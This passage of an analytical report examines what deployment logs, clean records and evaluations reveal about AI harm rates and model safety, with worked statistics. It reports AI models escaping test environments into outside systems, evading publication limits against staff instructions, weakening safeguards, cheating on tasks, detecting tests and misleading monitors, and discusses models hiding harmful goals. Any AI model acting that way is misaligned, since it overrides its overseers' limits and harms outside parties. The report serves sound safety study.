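| Replay | Differences between models in the tasks users bring and how they phrase them | The old users' tasks and the old model's earlier replies |
| Random assignment of requests | The same differences, on live requests | Tasks that nobody submits |
| Bans and outages | Users' decision to adopt AI | Work that leaves no public record |
| Sampling from a list | Thinking of AI, picking a product, phrasing the request, giving up | Screening of the list and the raters' choice of task |
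| Set questions from real accounts | Choosing the task and phrasing it | Who uses the product and joins the study |
| Task lists with tests of unsubmitted work | Thinking of AI and picking a product | Forgotten or confidential tasks, and people who decline |

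## How often harm occurs: from logged incidents to a rate

Companies also use deployment logs to count harm, such as replies that help someone make a weapon or encourage a delusion. Like a success rate, the count depends on what users choose to bring. It also depends on whether anyone notices the harm. The counted rate is the product of three factors:

counted rate = exposure × chance of harm given exposure × detection probability

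Exposure is how often users put the model in a situation where the harm could occur. The chance of harm given exposure describes how the model behaves in that situation. Detection probability is the chance that a person or a program notices a harmful event and counts it.

Suppose model A receives 10 dangerous requests per million conversations and complies with 20% of them, while model B receives 100 and complies with 5%. With perfect detection, the logs would contain 2 harmful replies per million conversations for A and 5 for B. A is four times as likely to comply with a dangerous request, but it looks safer because it receives fewer of them. If both models received 50 such requests per million conversations, A would comply with 10 and B with 2.5.

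Differences in detection can change the order again. If A's maker notices 90% of harmful replies and B's maker notices 30%, the logged counts are 1.8 and 1.5 per million, and B looks slightly safer.

The true number of harmful replies still matters for measuring how much harm each product did last month, and B did more. But someone choosing between the models needs the compliance rates. If all of B's users switched to A and kept making the same requests, they would receive 20 harmful replies per million conversations instead of 5.

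### How refusals, bans and rival products change exposure

A refusal can raise exposure, because some people reword the request and try again. Suppose 100 people each make a dangerous request, and the model complies with 10% of attempts. If everyone gives up after one refusal, the log holds 100 requests and 10 harmful replies. If everyone keeps trying until the model complies, up to five attempts, the log holds about 410 requests and 41 harmful replies. The compliance rate per request is 10% in both cases, but about four times as many people get what they wanted when everyone retries. A refusal can also lower exposure, because some people leave after one, as Kireyev found in several public datasets.

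Bans reduce exposure more abruptly. If a few accounts send 80 of B's 100 dangerous requests per million, banning them cuts B's rate from 5 to 1 per million, even though B still answers dangerous requests the same way. If the banned users move to A and the two products have equal traffic, A's rate rises from 2 to 18. They may instead run an open model on their own computers, where no company logs their requests.

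A company can also move risky conversations between its own models. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that ChatGPT had begun rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. If 100 of every million conversations a model handles are sensitive, and it mishandles 10% of those, rerouting 80 of them lowers its rate from 10 to 2 per million. The safer model's rate may rise because it now handles the hardest cases.

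### Signs of distress in ChatGPT conversations

In the same October 2025 post, OpenAI estimated how often ChatGPT's users show signs of serious distress.

| Sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The categories overlap, and the two suicide figures use different definitions. The user figure counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, so 0.15% of them would be about 1.2 million people a week.

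These figures estimate how many people in distress used ChatGPT, not how many it harmed. Most of these people may have received a helpful reply or been no worse off.

OpenAI classified conversations using detailed written definitions that outside clinicians had reviewed. It did not publish the size of the sample or the accuracy of the automated detection, and it warned that the estimates could change materially. With events this rare, false alarms matter as much as missed cases:

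measured share = true share × detection probability + (1 − true share) × false alarm rate

Suppose 0.05% of users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else would flag 0.07% of all users, and three in seven of those flagged would be false alarms. If the true share were instead 0.14%, a detector that finds only half the cases and has no false alarms would also flag 0.07%.

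The estimates miss people who never put their distress into words and people who did not use ChatGPT that week. They also don't cover what happened after the conversation, so a user who harms themselves the next day looks the same in the log as one who calls a helpline.

For the second factor, OpenAI published the relative change but not the rate itself. It estimated that its latest update had reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80% in these areas, but a 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. OpenAI did publish rates for its tests. On difficult mental health conversations, for example, 92% of the new model's replies met OpenAI's standards, compared with 27% for the previous version. But OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so multiplying the 8% failure rate by the 0.01% of messages would not give a rate of harm. The standard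 is also uncertain, since clinicians who rated the same replies agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

In August 2026 Transluce, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published results from a test that held exposure fixed. It used over 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 AI model versions. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about real chats to make the simulations more realistic. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as stories and roleplay about suicide. Such a test can compare models fairly, but logs are needed to find out how often real users ask for roleplay about suicide.

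Other reporting concerns detection. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who cannot keep up with disturbing messages. Such a backlog can hide a trend. If reviewers can read 1,000 flagged conversations a day and the system flags 2,000, they see half. If the number flagged doubles, they see a quarter, and their count of confirmed cases stays about the same. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covers a report of failures in parental alerts. Counting these alerts to estimate how many teenagers are at risk would miss the cases in which no alert went out.

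### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues, an Anthropic-led team, looked for a less visible harm. They call a person disempowered when a conversation leads them to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. A user might, for example, come to believe in a conspiracy because Claude kept confirming it, or send a partner a message that Claude wrote and later regret it.

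The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out less relevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from none to severe. It mostly rated the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or what they did next.

Severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two kinds was rarer, but each still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Around one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Sharma and colleagues also found evidence that harm had actually happened, with distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and regretted or misaligned actions in 0.018%.

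They describe the last two figures as likely lower bounds, because the grader could find a case only if the user revealed it in the same conversation. Most users who had taken on false beliefs still held them and expressed no regret. Complaints would be an even worse guide to how often harm occurs, because in a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

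Errors in screening and grading could make the severe rates too high or too low. The screening model kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations in a validation set and missed the rest. For the main ratings, over 95% of Opus 4.5's grades were within one level of a human's. This standard is loose for a rare category because it still accepts a moderate case that Opus rates as severe. If 1.5% of conversations were moderate and Opus rated one in 50 of those as severe, these errors would make up 0.03% of all conversations, or about two fifths of the 0.076% rate.

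The screening also removed users who showed malicious intent, on the grounds that Claude should not empower them. The study therefore provides little evidence about harm to third parties. It also examined each conversation separately, so it could miss someone who becomes dependent on Claude through many short chats that each look harmless.

The overall rate depends heavily on what people talk about. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of the traffic. If software has a rate of 0.5%, relationships account for 5% of conversations, and everything else has a rate of 1.5%, the overall rate is 1.4%. If relationships then grow to 10% of conversations at the expense of software, the overall rate rises to 1.8%, even though Claude behaves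 as before. The share of personal chats did grow that winter.

Disempowerment potential also increased in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the increase to those models. The people who leave feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more and so brought it more personal decisions. Replaying the same conversations with old and new models would show whether the models' behavior had changed.

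### What routine processing removes

Studies of general use often exclude dangerous conversations on purpose. For their January 2026 analysis of how Claude use varies by place, Appel and colleagues removed conversations that Anthropic's systems had flagged as possible safety violations. They dropped all data from the Seychelles and Wyoming because much of the traffic from both was abusive. They also left out conversations sent through VPNs, which someone planning a crime has good reason to use because they hide a user's location.

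The privacy rules then removed small groups from the published data. A country, or a combination of country and task, needed at least 15 conversations and 5 accounts to be included. A group of similar requests needed at least 500 conversations and 250 accounts. In a sample of a million conversations, 400 about the same type of fraud would therefore not appear as a separate group. At the same rate, if the product handled 100 million conversations a day, 40,000 of them would be about that fraud. A network of 200 accounts would also fall below the minimum, however many conversations it had.

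These choices make sense in a study of the economy, but because of them, a reader who finds no dangerous requests in the published tables learns almost nothing about how common such requests are.

Anthropic removed less when it ran analyses for three outside research teams, at Stanford, Oxford and METR, in 2026. According to Anthropic's appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), it shared most of the results that described misuse but redacted those that explained how users had got around its safeguards. In total, it redacted or removed groups of conversations that made up between 3.0% and 4.3% of the conversations in each study.

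The same appendix warns that harm can also be overstated. The instructions for describing groups encourage Claude to name harmful behaviour clearly, and Claude tends to report even minor problems. For example, it may describe a correct answer given without hedging as "overconfidence". If a question requires Claude to identify a problem, it will find one in every conversation. Anthropic therefore advises against using the groups to measure how common a harm is, and recommends questions with fixed answers, including one for "nothing notable". A study can thus miss the rarest harms because of the size threshold and exaggerate the more common ones that remain.

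Tests can also distort the estimated rate of harm. In its study of agents' tool calls, Anthropic had Claude score the risk of each group of similar actions from 1 to 10. One of the highest-scoring groups, at 6.0, involved hidden code for stealing access keys. Anthropic believes that many such thefts were tests, and it could not tell whether the financial trades that agents ordered ever took place. Counting all these actions as incidents would overstate the harm, but removing everything that looks like a test would also remove the actions of real attackers who describe their work as a test.

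In a separate review, Anthropic knew who had written the messages. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 searched the contractors' messages for harmful biological content and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, or 9 per million chats. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. That left 62, or 0.5 per million chats, and staff who read them found no clearly concerning misuse.

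### What a count of zero allows

A count of zero leaves room for some harm, and the possible amount is easy to calculate. If each conversation independently has a chance p of containing a harmful event, the chance of seeing none in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For rare events it is approximately

p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. No events in a million random conversations therefore means a rate of at most about 3 per million, at 95% confidence.

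This assumes perfect detection. If the detection probability is d, the limit becomes 3/(n × d). With a detection probability of 30%, it rises to 10 per million. Over a billion conversations, that would allow up to 10,000 harmful events, though the true number could be zero. To bring the limit down to one event per billion conversations, a company with 30% detection would have to examine 10 billion random conversations and find no harmful events.

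Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgments in their 1.5 million conversations. With perfect detection, this would put the rate below 2 per million. But the grader could recognise a case only if the user expressed regret about it during the conversation. If one in 1,000 affected users does so, the upper limit rises to 2,000 per million (0.2%), higher than the measured rates for the other two kinds of harm. Sharma and colleagues rightly decline to treat the zero as evidence that the harm is absent.

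Companies can estimate the probability that a grader detects a harmful conversation by planting known cases in the log. If the grader flags 60 of 200 realistic planted conversations, it detects about 30% of conversations like those. The estimate may be too high for real cases, because researchers can only plant the kinds of harm they have thought of.

A search can also miss events in records it doesn't cover. In 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. The scan had left out a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. A wider scan of 481 million transcripts, mostly from other tests and training, found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

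The formula also treats conversations as independent. Suppose the million conversations come from 100,000 people, and the harm occurs in every conversation with a few vulnerable users and in no others. The sample then contains only 100,000 independent cases, and the upper limit is 30 per million users.

Zero incidents are even weaker evidence of how the model handles dangerous requests. If a million conversations include only 10 such requests and the model complies with none, the 95% upper confidence limit on its compliance rate is still 26%, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 5%. A controlled evaluation with 1,000 dangerous requests and no compliance would lower that limit to 0.3% for requests of that kind.

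A clean record can be misleading. In the first example, model A has a 14% chance of no recorded harm in a random million conversations if detection is perfect, while model B has a 0.7% chance. If only 30% of harms are detected, the chances rise to 55% and 22%. Model A is more likely to have a clean record in both cases, even though it complies more readily with dangerous requests, because it receives fewer of them.

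### Forecasting behaviour that never occurred in testing

A test that records only whether each reply was harmful discards information about how likely a harmful reply was. For example, a model may comply with a dangerous prompt only once in 1,000 tries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these small probabilities to predict failures in a deployment much larger than the test.

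A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces a given behaviour. Researchers can estimate it by sampling many replies to the same prompt. For one exact reply, they can calculate the probability directly from the model, which takes much less computation. Most prompts have elicitation probabilities close to zero, so much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities.

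Extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large observations, suggests how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts. If p is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, Jones and colleagues assume that for large n

−ln p = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that they estimate from the ten highest probabilities in the test. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then multiplies −ln p by the same fraction. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%. The fraction is two thirds, and the forecast continues as follows:

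| Number of prompts | −ln p | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.1 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.0 | 13% |

A test with one reply per prompt would probably have found no harmful replies. A deployment with 100,000 prompts is forecast to include one that draws a harmful reply about 13% of the time.

Many prompts that are each unlikely to produce the behaviour can together pose as much risk as one prompt that is likely to. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of producing it, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk by combining the probabilities measured in the test with the extreme ones they predicted.

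To check the method, they had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from up to 1,000 of the prompts and compared them with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across the different sample sizes, 72% were that close.

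The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard bell-shaped curve to all the prompts. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a company to release a model that isn't ready.

The researchers also tried the method on misaligned actions. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet instructions for different jobs and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the model's highest chance of choosing the bad option were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the test had made the bad option the more likely choice. Answers to multiple-choice questions may also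 poorly predict what an agent would do with real tools.

The method assumes that the test prompts and the deployment prompts come from the same mix. Jones and colleagues ensured this by drawing both from the same generated set, but a company's users may send a different mix. Suppose one real prompt in 10,000 uses a new trick that works half the time. A test of 1,000 random prompts has only about a 10% chance of including the trick, and nobody could infer that it exists from the pattern among ordinary prompts. In a deployment of a billion prompts, the trick would succeed about 50,000 times.

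Jones and colleagues suggest taking test prompts from past use or a small trial release. Those prompts still reflect what people asked an earlier model or what the first users tried, and attackers will change their approach once they see which prompts fail. The experiments covered deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the test, but forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion would mean extrapolating a millionfold. The researchers propose updating the forecast from live traffic during deployment, which would shorten the extrapolation and make it less sensitive to changes in what users ask.

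## Whether clean logs show that a model is safe

Professional evaluators give some weight to the argument that a model is safe if millions of people have used it for months and nobody has reported a disaster. In early 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and said it would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks "without major incidents".

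The argument has five premises:

1. Situations that would trigger the dangerous behaviour have arisen.
2. A dangerous model would have acted in those situations.
3. The act would have left a trace.
4. Someone would have found the trace and understood it.
5. Future use will resemble past use.

Multiplying the chances of premises 1 to 4, each on the condition that the ones before it hold, gives d, the chance that someone would have caught a dangerous model by now. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous before anyone looks at the logs, a clean record changes it to

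p × (1 − d) / (p × (1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose the probability p that a model is dangerous is 10% before anyone checks the logs. If it is dangerous, there is a 50% chance that the right situation for dangerous behavior has arisen, an 80% chance that the model then acted, a 90% chance that the action left a trace and a 50% chance that someone found the trace. Multiplying these gives an 18% probability, d, that someone would have found evidence of the danger. A clean record therefore lowers the probability that the model is dangerous only from 10% to 8.4%. If d were 90%, the same record would lower it to 1.1%.

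### One recorded case and none

A single confirmed case of unsafe behaviour is much stronger evidence than clean logs, because it proves that the behaviour is possible. OpenAI disclosed several such cases in 2026. In July it said that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods, whose internal use the company paused. The model often kept looking for ways around restrictions, and it once published results on a public website after staff had told it to share them only internally. In October, according to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic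 AI behaviour.

These cases do not show how often such incidents happen. California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which, the state says, agents escaped test environments. Eighty escapes would be a rate of 0.8% if there were 10,000 test runs, but less than one in a million if there were 100 million. The cases are also weak evidence about ordinary products because they occurred in tests or internal use.

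### Situations that ordinary use does not create

The variety of real use is the best reason to think that dangerous situations have already arisen. Users paste in strange documents, give contradictory instructions and connect models to badly configured software. Over billions of conversations, they create many situations that no evaluator would have imagined.

Some situations may not arise even when a model has many users. Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 covers eight ways a model could cause serious harm, including poisoning the data used to train later models and copying itself out of the company's control. Someone asking for a recipe gives the model no opportunity to do either, so even a billion such conversations can leave these behaviours untested.

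Logs of use inside an AI company are more informative. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers the later model Claude Mythos Preview, notes that staff use the model widely as an autonomous agent and that it has the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the report considers.

Dangerous situations can also require an unusual combination of conditions. In the four incidents in which Claude broke into outside systems, the task was to break into a computer, Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access, and a configuration error had left the internet open. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. It considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. If a harm requires three independent conditions that each occur in one session in 1,000, all three occur together in one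 session in a billion. A log of 100 million sessions then has about a one in ten chance of containing any case of the harm.

### Selection by release

Public logs exist only for models and safeguards that passed a company's review. Suppose a company builds 20 models, four of which would cause a serious incident within a year of release. Its reviewers hold back three of those four and two of the 16 safe ones. Of the 15 models released, one causes an incident, a rate of 7%. If the company had released all 20, the rate would have been 20%. The reviews lowered the rate, so the 7% can't be used to show that they are unnecessary.

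Companies keep some models internal, so logs of public use don't cover them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not intend to release an internal model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos. Anthropic may be withholding the model because of danger, or it may have built the model specifically for internal work.

A company can also release one model with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Fable's logs record what the model and its safeguards did together. If the safeguards stop 9,999 of 10,000 dangerous requests, only one reaches the model,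 and the logs cannot show whether the model would have complied with 5% or 95% of the others.

Clean Fable logs are therefore good evidence that the safeguards work against the people who use Fable, but poor evidence of how much the underlying model could help an attacker who got around them. In Anthropic's incidents, for example, the models were running without the usual cybersecurity safeguards because the tests were meant to measure their full ability. Anthropic later ran Fable 5's safeguards on transcripts of the three incidents it had studied in depth and found that the safeguards would have blocked all three. In a Fable log, the same attempts would have appeared as sessions that ended early.

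Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model was also running without those safeguards. Some logs do cover use without safeguards. The Next Web reports that contractor chats ran for eleven months without biological filters, but contractors are not a representative sample of people who want to build a weapon.

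### Models that hold back

Even if a model has had an opportunity to do harm, it may not have taken it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* argues, however, that Opus 4.6 and its predecessors could not have reliably concealed consistent harmful goals across so much use, so staff would have seen warning signs. This argument is strongest when opportunities are common. A model that gives itself away once in 10,000 opportunities would be expected to do so ten times in 100,000, and would almost certainly do so at least once.

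Clean logs are weaker evidence when a model waits for rare opportunities. If only ten arise, the same model has a 0.1% chance of giving itself away, however many other conversations it has. Anthropic acknowledges that a model could in principle decide that it cannot risk getting caught, and do nothing noticeable for months after release. Anthropic writes that in that case, good behaviour in high-stakes use would not be sufficient evidence that the model is safe. It considers this scenario very unlikely for models no more capable than Opus 4.6.

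Anthropic tested directly whether Opus 4.6 could misbehave so rarely that the behaviour never appeared in testing but appeared at least once in a larger deployment. The model did badly, but Anthropic concluded that the test had clearly failed to draw out its full ability, and placed little confidence in the result.

### Traces that nobody reads

Logs preserve evidence better than most records do. A transcript shows each command an agent ran and often the reasoning it wrote beforehand, and a company can search old transcripts again when it learns what to look for. Anthropic found its four incidents this way.

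Some harmful acts leave no distinctive trace in the logs. If a model deliberately puts less effort into safety research, its transcript may look the same as one from a model that is bad at the work. METR observed that Opus 4.6 often excused incomplete solutions, for example by describing a problem as "unlikely to affect core functionality". A reader cannot easily tell whether such an excuse is an honest misjudgment or an attempt to hide a failure.

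Even obvious traces are useful only if someone looks for them. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January and the other three between April and July 2026, but Anthropic didn't start searching until 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Until then, Anthropic's record of such break-ins was clean only because nobody had checked it thoroughly. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations affected by the incidents it found first, and neither had noticed anything.

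The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, uses these incidents to challenge Anthropic's claim that it would notice if its models behaved badly. The objection is fair, although the incidents happened in an outside partner's test environment, which Anthropic was not watching as closely as its own systems. Even on its own systems, Anthropic was monitoring only about 10% of its staff's Claude Code use when METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 assessment. If the monitored sessions were chosen at random, a single harmful session would have had a 10% chance of being monitored. With ten harmful sessions, the chance of monitoring at least one would have been 65%.

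An automated monitor can also misinterpret a trace. In the most worrying incident involving Mythos 5, the model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were a simulation, despite considerable evidence that they were real. One of Anthropic's monitors treated this reasoning as accurate when run on the transcript, and flagged only around 1% of the model's actions. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. Anthropic is now trying to make the monitor harder to mislead.

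### Reports of detected misuse

Companies also publish reports about people they have caught misusing their models. Anthropic (2026) described cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and tried to measure how much AI had added to the speed, scale and depth of the harm. Such a report covers only misuse that the company detected and chose to describe.

Suppose 60 unskilled groups and 40 skilled ones misuse a model, and the company catches half of the unskilled groups but only 5% of the skilled ones. It catches 32 groups, of which 30 are unskilled. If AI makes unskilled groups twice as effective and skilled groups five times as effective, it multiplies effectiveness by an average of 3.2 across all 100 groups but 2.2 among those caught. The company could instead overestimate the average gain if the groups that gain most also attract the most attention.

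A rise in the number of cases is equally hard to interpret, because the company may have improved its detection. A model's absence from the report also does not show that it is hard to misuse, since fewer people may be able to use it. Anthropic's cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which far more people can use than Mythos.

The reports are still valuable for purposes that don't require representative cases. Each confirmed case proves that someone could misuse the model in that way despite the safeguards in place at the time, and the true number of cases is at least the number confirmed. Defenders can also look for the same methods elsewhere.

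### When later use differs from earlier use

A clean record is most useful for predicting future behaviour when the model, its users and what it can access stay much the same. Successive models often share training methods, which gives some reason to expect them to behave similarly. Anthropic calls this a continuity argument, but gave it less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 was larger than the jumps between previous releases.

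OpenAI's long-running model shows how clean logs can mislead people about whether a model is safe. Earlier models gave up when they met the restriction on publishing results, but the new model spent an hour finding a way around it. The earlier models' logs were clean partly because those models lacked the persistence or skill to do the same. They may also have been willing to respect limits, but nobody could have distinguished between these causes from the logs.

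The evidence may also become outdated before a company uses it. In its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) left out most of what it had learned from the public use of Claude Opus 4. It wanted an argument that could also cover later models with similar abilities and risks, which would not yet have a record of public use.

### Why tests cannot replace real use

Controlled evaluations can create dangerous situations deliberately, but a model may recognise that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that this can distort the result in either direction. A model may behave well because it expects to be checked, or badly because it thinks its actions have no consequences.

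Models reason about being tested or judged far more often in tests than in real use. Williams and colleagues looked for "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how others are overseeing or judging it. GPT-5.2 did this in 62% to 76% of samples from alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but in 0.12% of real conversations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model so often said that it was being tested.

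A model that never mentions a test may still have recognised one. The same study trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models, and in every model the classifiers could distinguish test prompts from real ones better than chance. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often Beam, a language model, mentioned being tested during safety evaluations and during real use. The rates were similar except in a test of attempts to bypass its safeguards, but the report warns that not mentioning a test is not evidence that the model was unaware of it.

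A test can still represent real use even if the model suspects it is being tested. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute collected real Claude Code sessions from the institute's staff to compare with test scenarios. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) explains that if an odd task makes a model suspicious, the same task would probably do so in real use. Suspicion caused by an artificial test environment is a larger problem because it would disappear after release.

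Recent evidence suggests that ordinary safety tests are poor at predicting how a model behaves after release. Williams and colleagues examined kinds of prohibited content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. OpenAI's existing tests predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, only slightly better than chance, while replay predicted it 92% of the time. Replay would also have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

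Replay can miss rare failures, just as the logs it draws on can. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

Anthropic's experience after its incidents shows how hard it is to build a realistic test of rare behaviour. Its audits before release had given no warning of misconduct this serious. It then built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. But the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% could overstate how often they would act this way against a real company.

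OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that companies should combine tests with limited use under close monitoring. With its long-running model, for example, staff noticed failures that the existing tests had missed, paused access and turned the failures into new tests. OpenAI reports that improving the model's results on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This supports a cautious release to a few monitored users, but offers much less support for treating a wide release as safe because nobody has complained.

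OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. This clean record is more informative than one of the same length without monitoring, because OpenAI was now monitoring whole sessions for the behaviour that had caused the pause. But the record covers a short period and a limited group of users.

### Deployment experience in Anthropic's risk reports

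Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 argued that the model's training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals, that tests and monitoring had found none, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals. METR, an outside evaluator, reviewed the report and mostly agreed with the argument about training. It also agreed that Anthropic had found no evidence of dangerous goals, but was uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could have hidden them.

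METR's two main concerns were that the model might have recognised that Anthropic's scenarios were artificial, and that Anthropic's assessment had missed misbehaviour METR knew about. While measuring time horizons, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in the same way.

The second concern was thin evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace a junior researcher within three months, even with better tools. Five of them had originally said that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them.

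Public use helps fill this second gap. In its comment about the weeks without major incidents, METR also mentions the lack of "dramatic new capability demonstrations". Many users would have been eager to show that Opus 4.6 could do a researcher's job, so their failure to do so is some evidence that it could not. In a separate review of Anthropic's claims about automated research, METR (2026) lists impressions from public use among its evidence.

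Public use provides much less evidence about sabotage. Most of the eight kinds of harm would take place inside an AI company or a government, and few members of the public give the model access to either. A few weeks is also a short time to detect a plan whose effects might appear only in later models.

The record available to METR was also incomplete. METR finished its review in March, two months after an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test. Anthropic did not discover the incident until August, so neither organisation could take it into account. METR's statement about public use was still accurate, because the incident happened in a test.

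In April, Anthropic used the lack of warning signs from Opus 4.6 and earlier models as part of its case that Mythos Preview was safe. The incidents weaken the assumption that Anthropic would quickly notice serious misbehaviour. They do not refute its specific claim that those earlier models had no hidden long-term goals, because in each incident Claude was pursuing the task it had been given, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal the evidence.

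In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and Axios reports that the company cited the recent cybersecurity incidents. According to thezvi, the trust that oversees Anthropic could have requested an outside review of that report but had not. Anthropic has since signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents. METR will have access to staff and to transcripts from outside the incident period, so it can look for cases that Anthropic missed.
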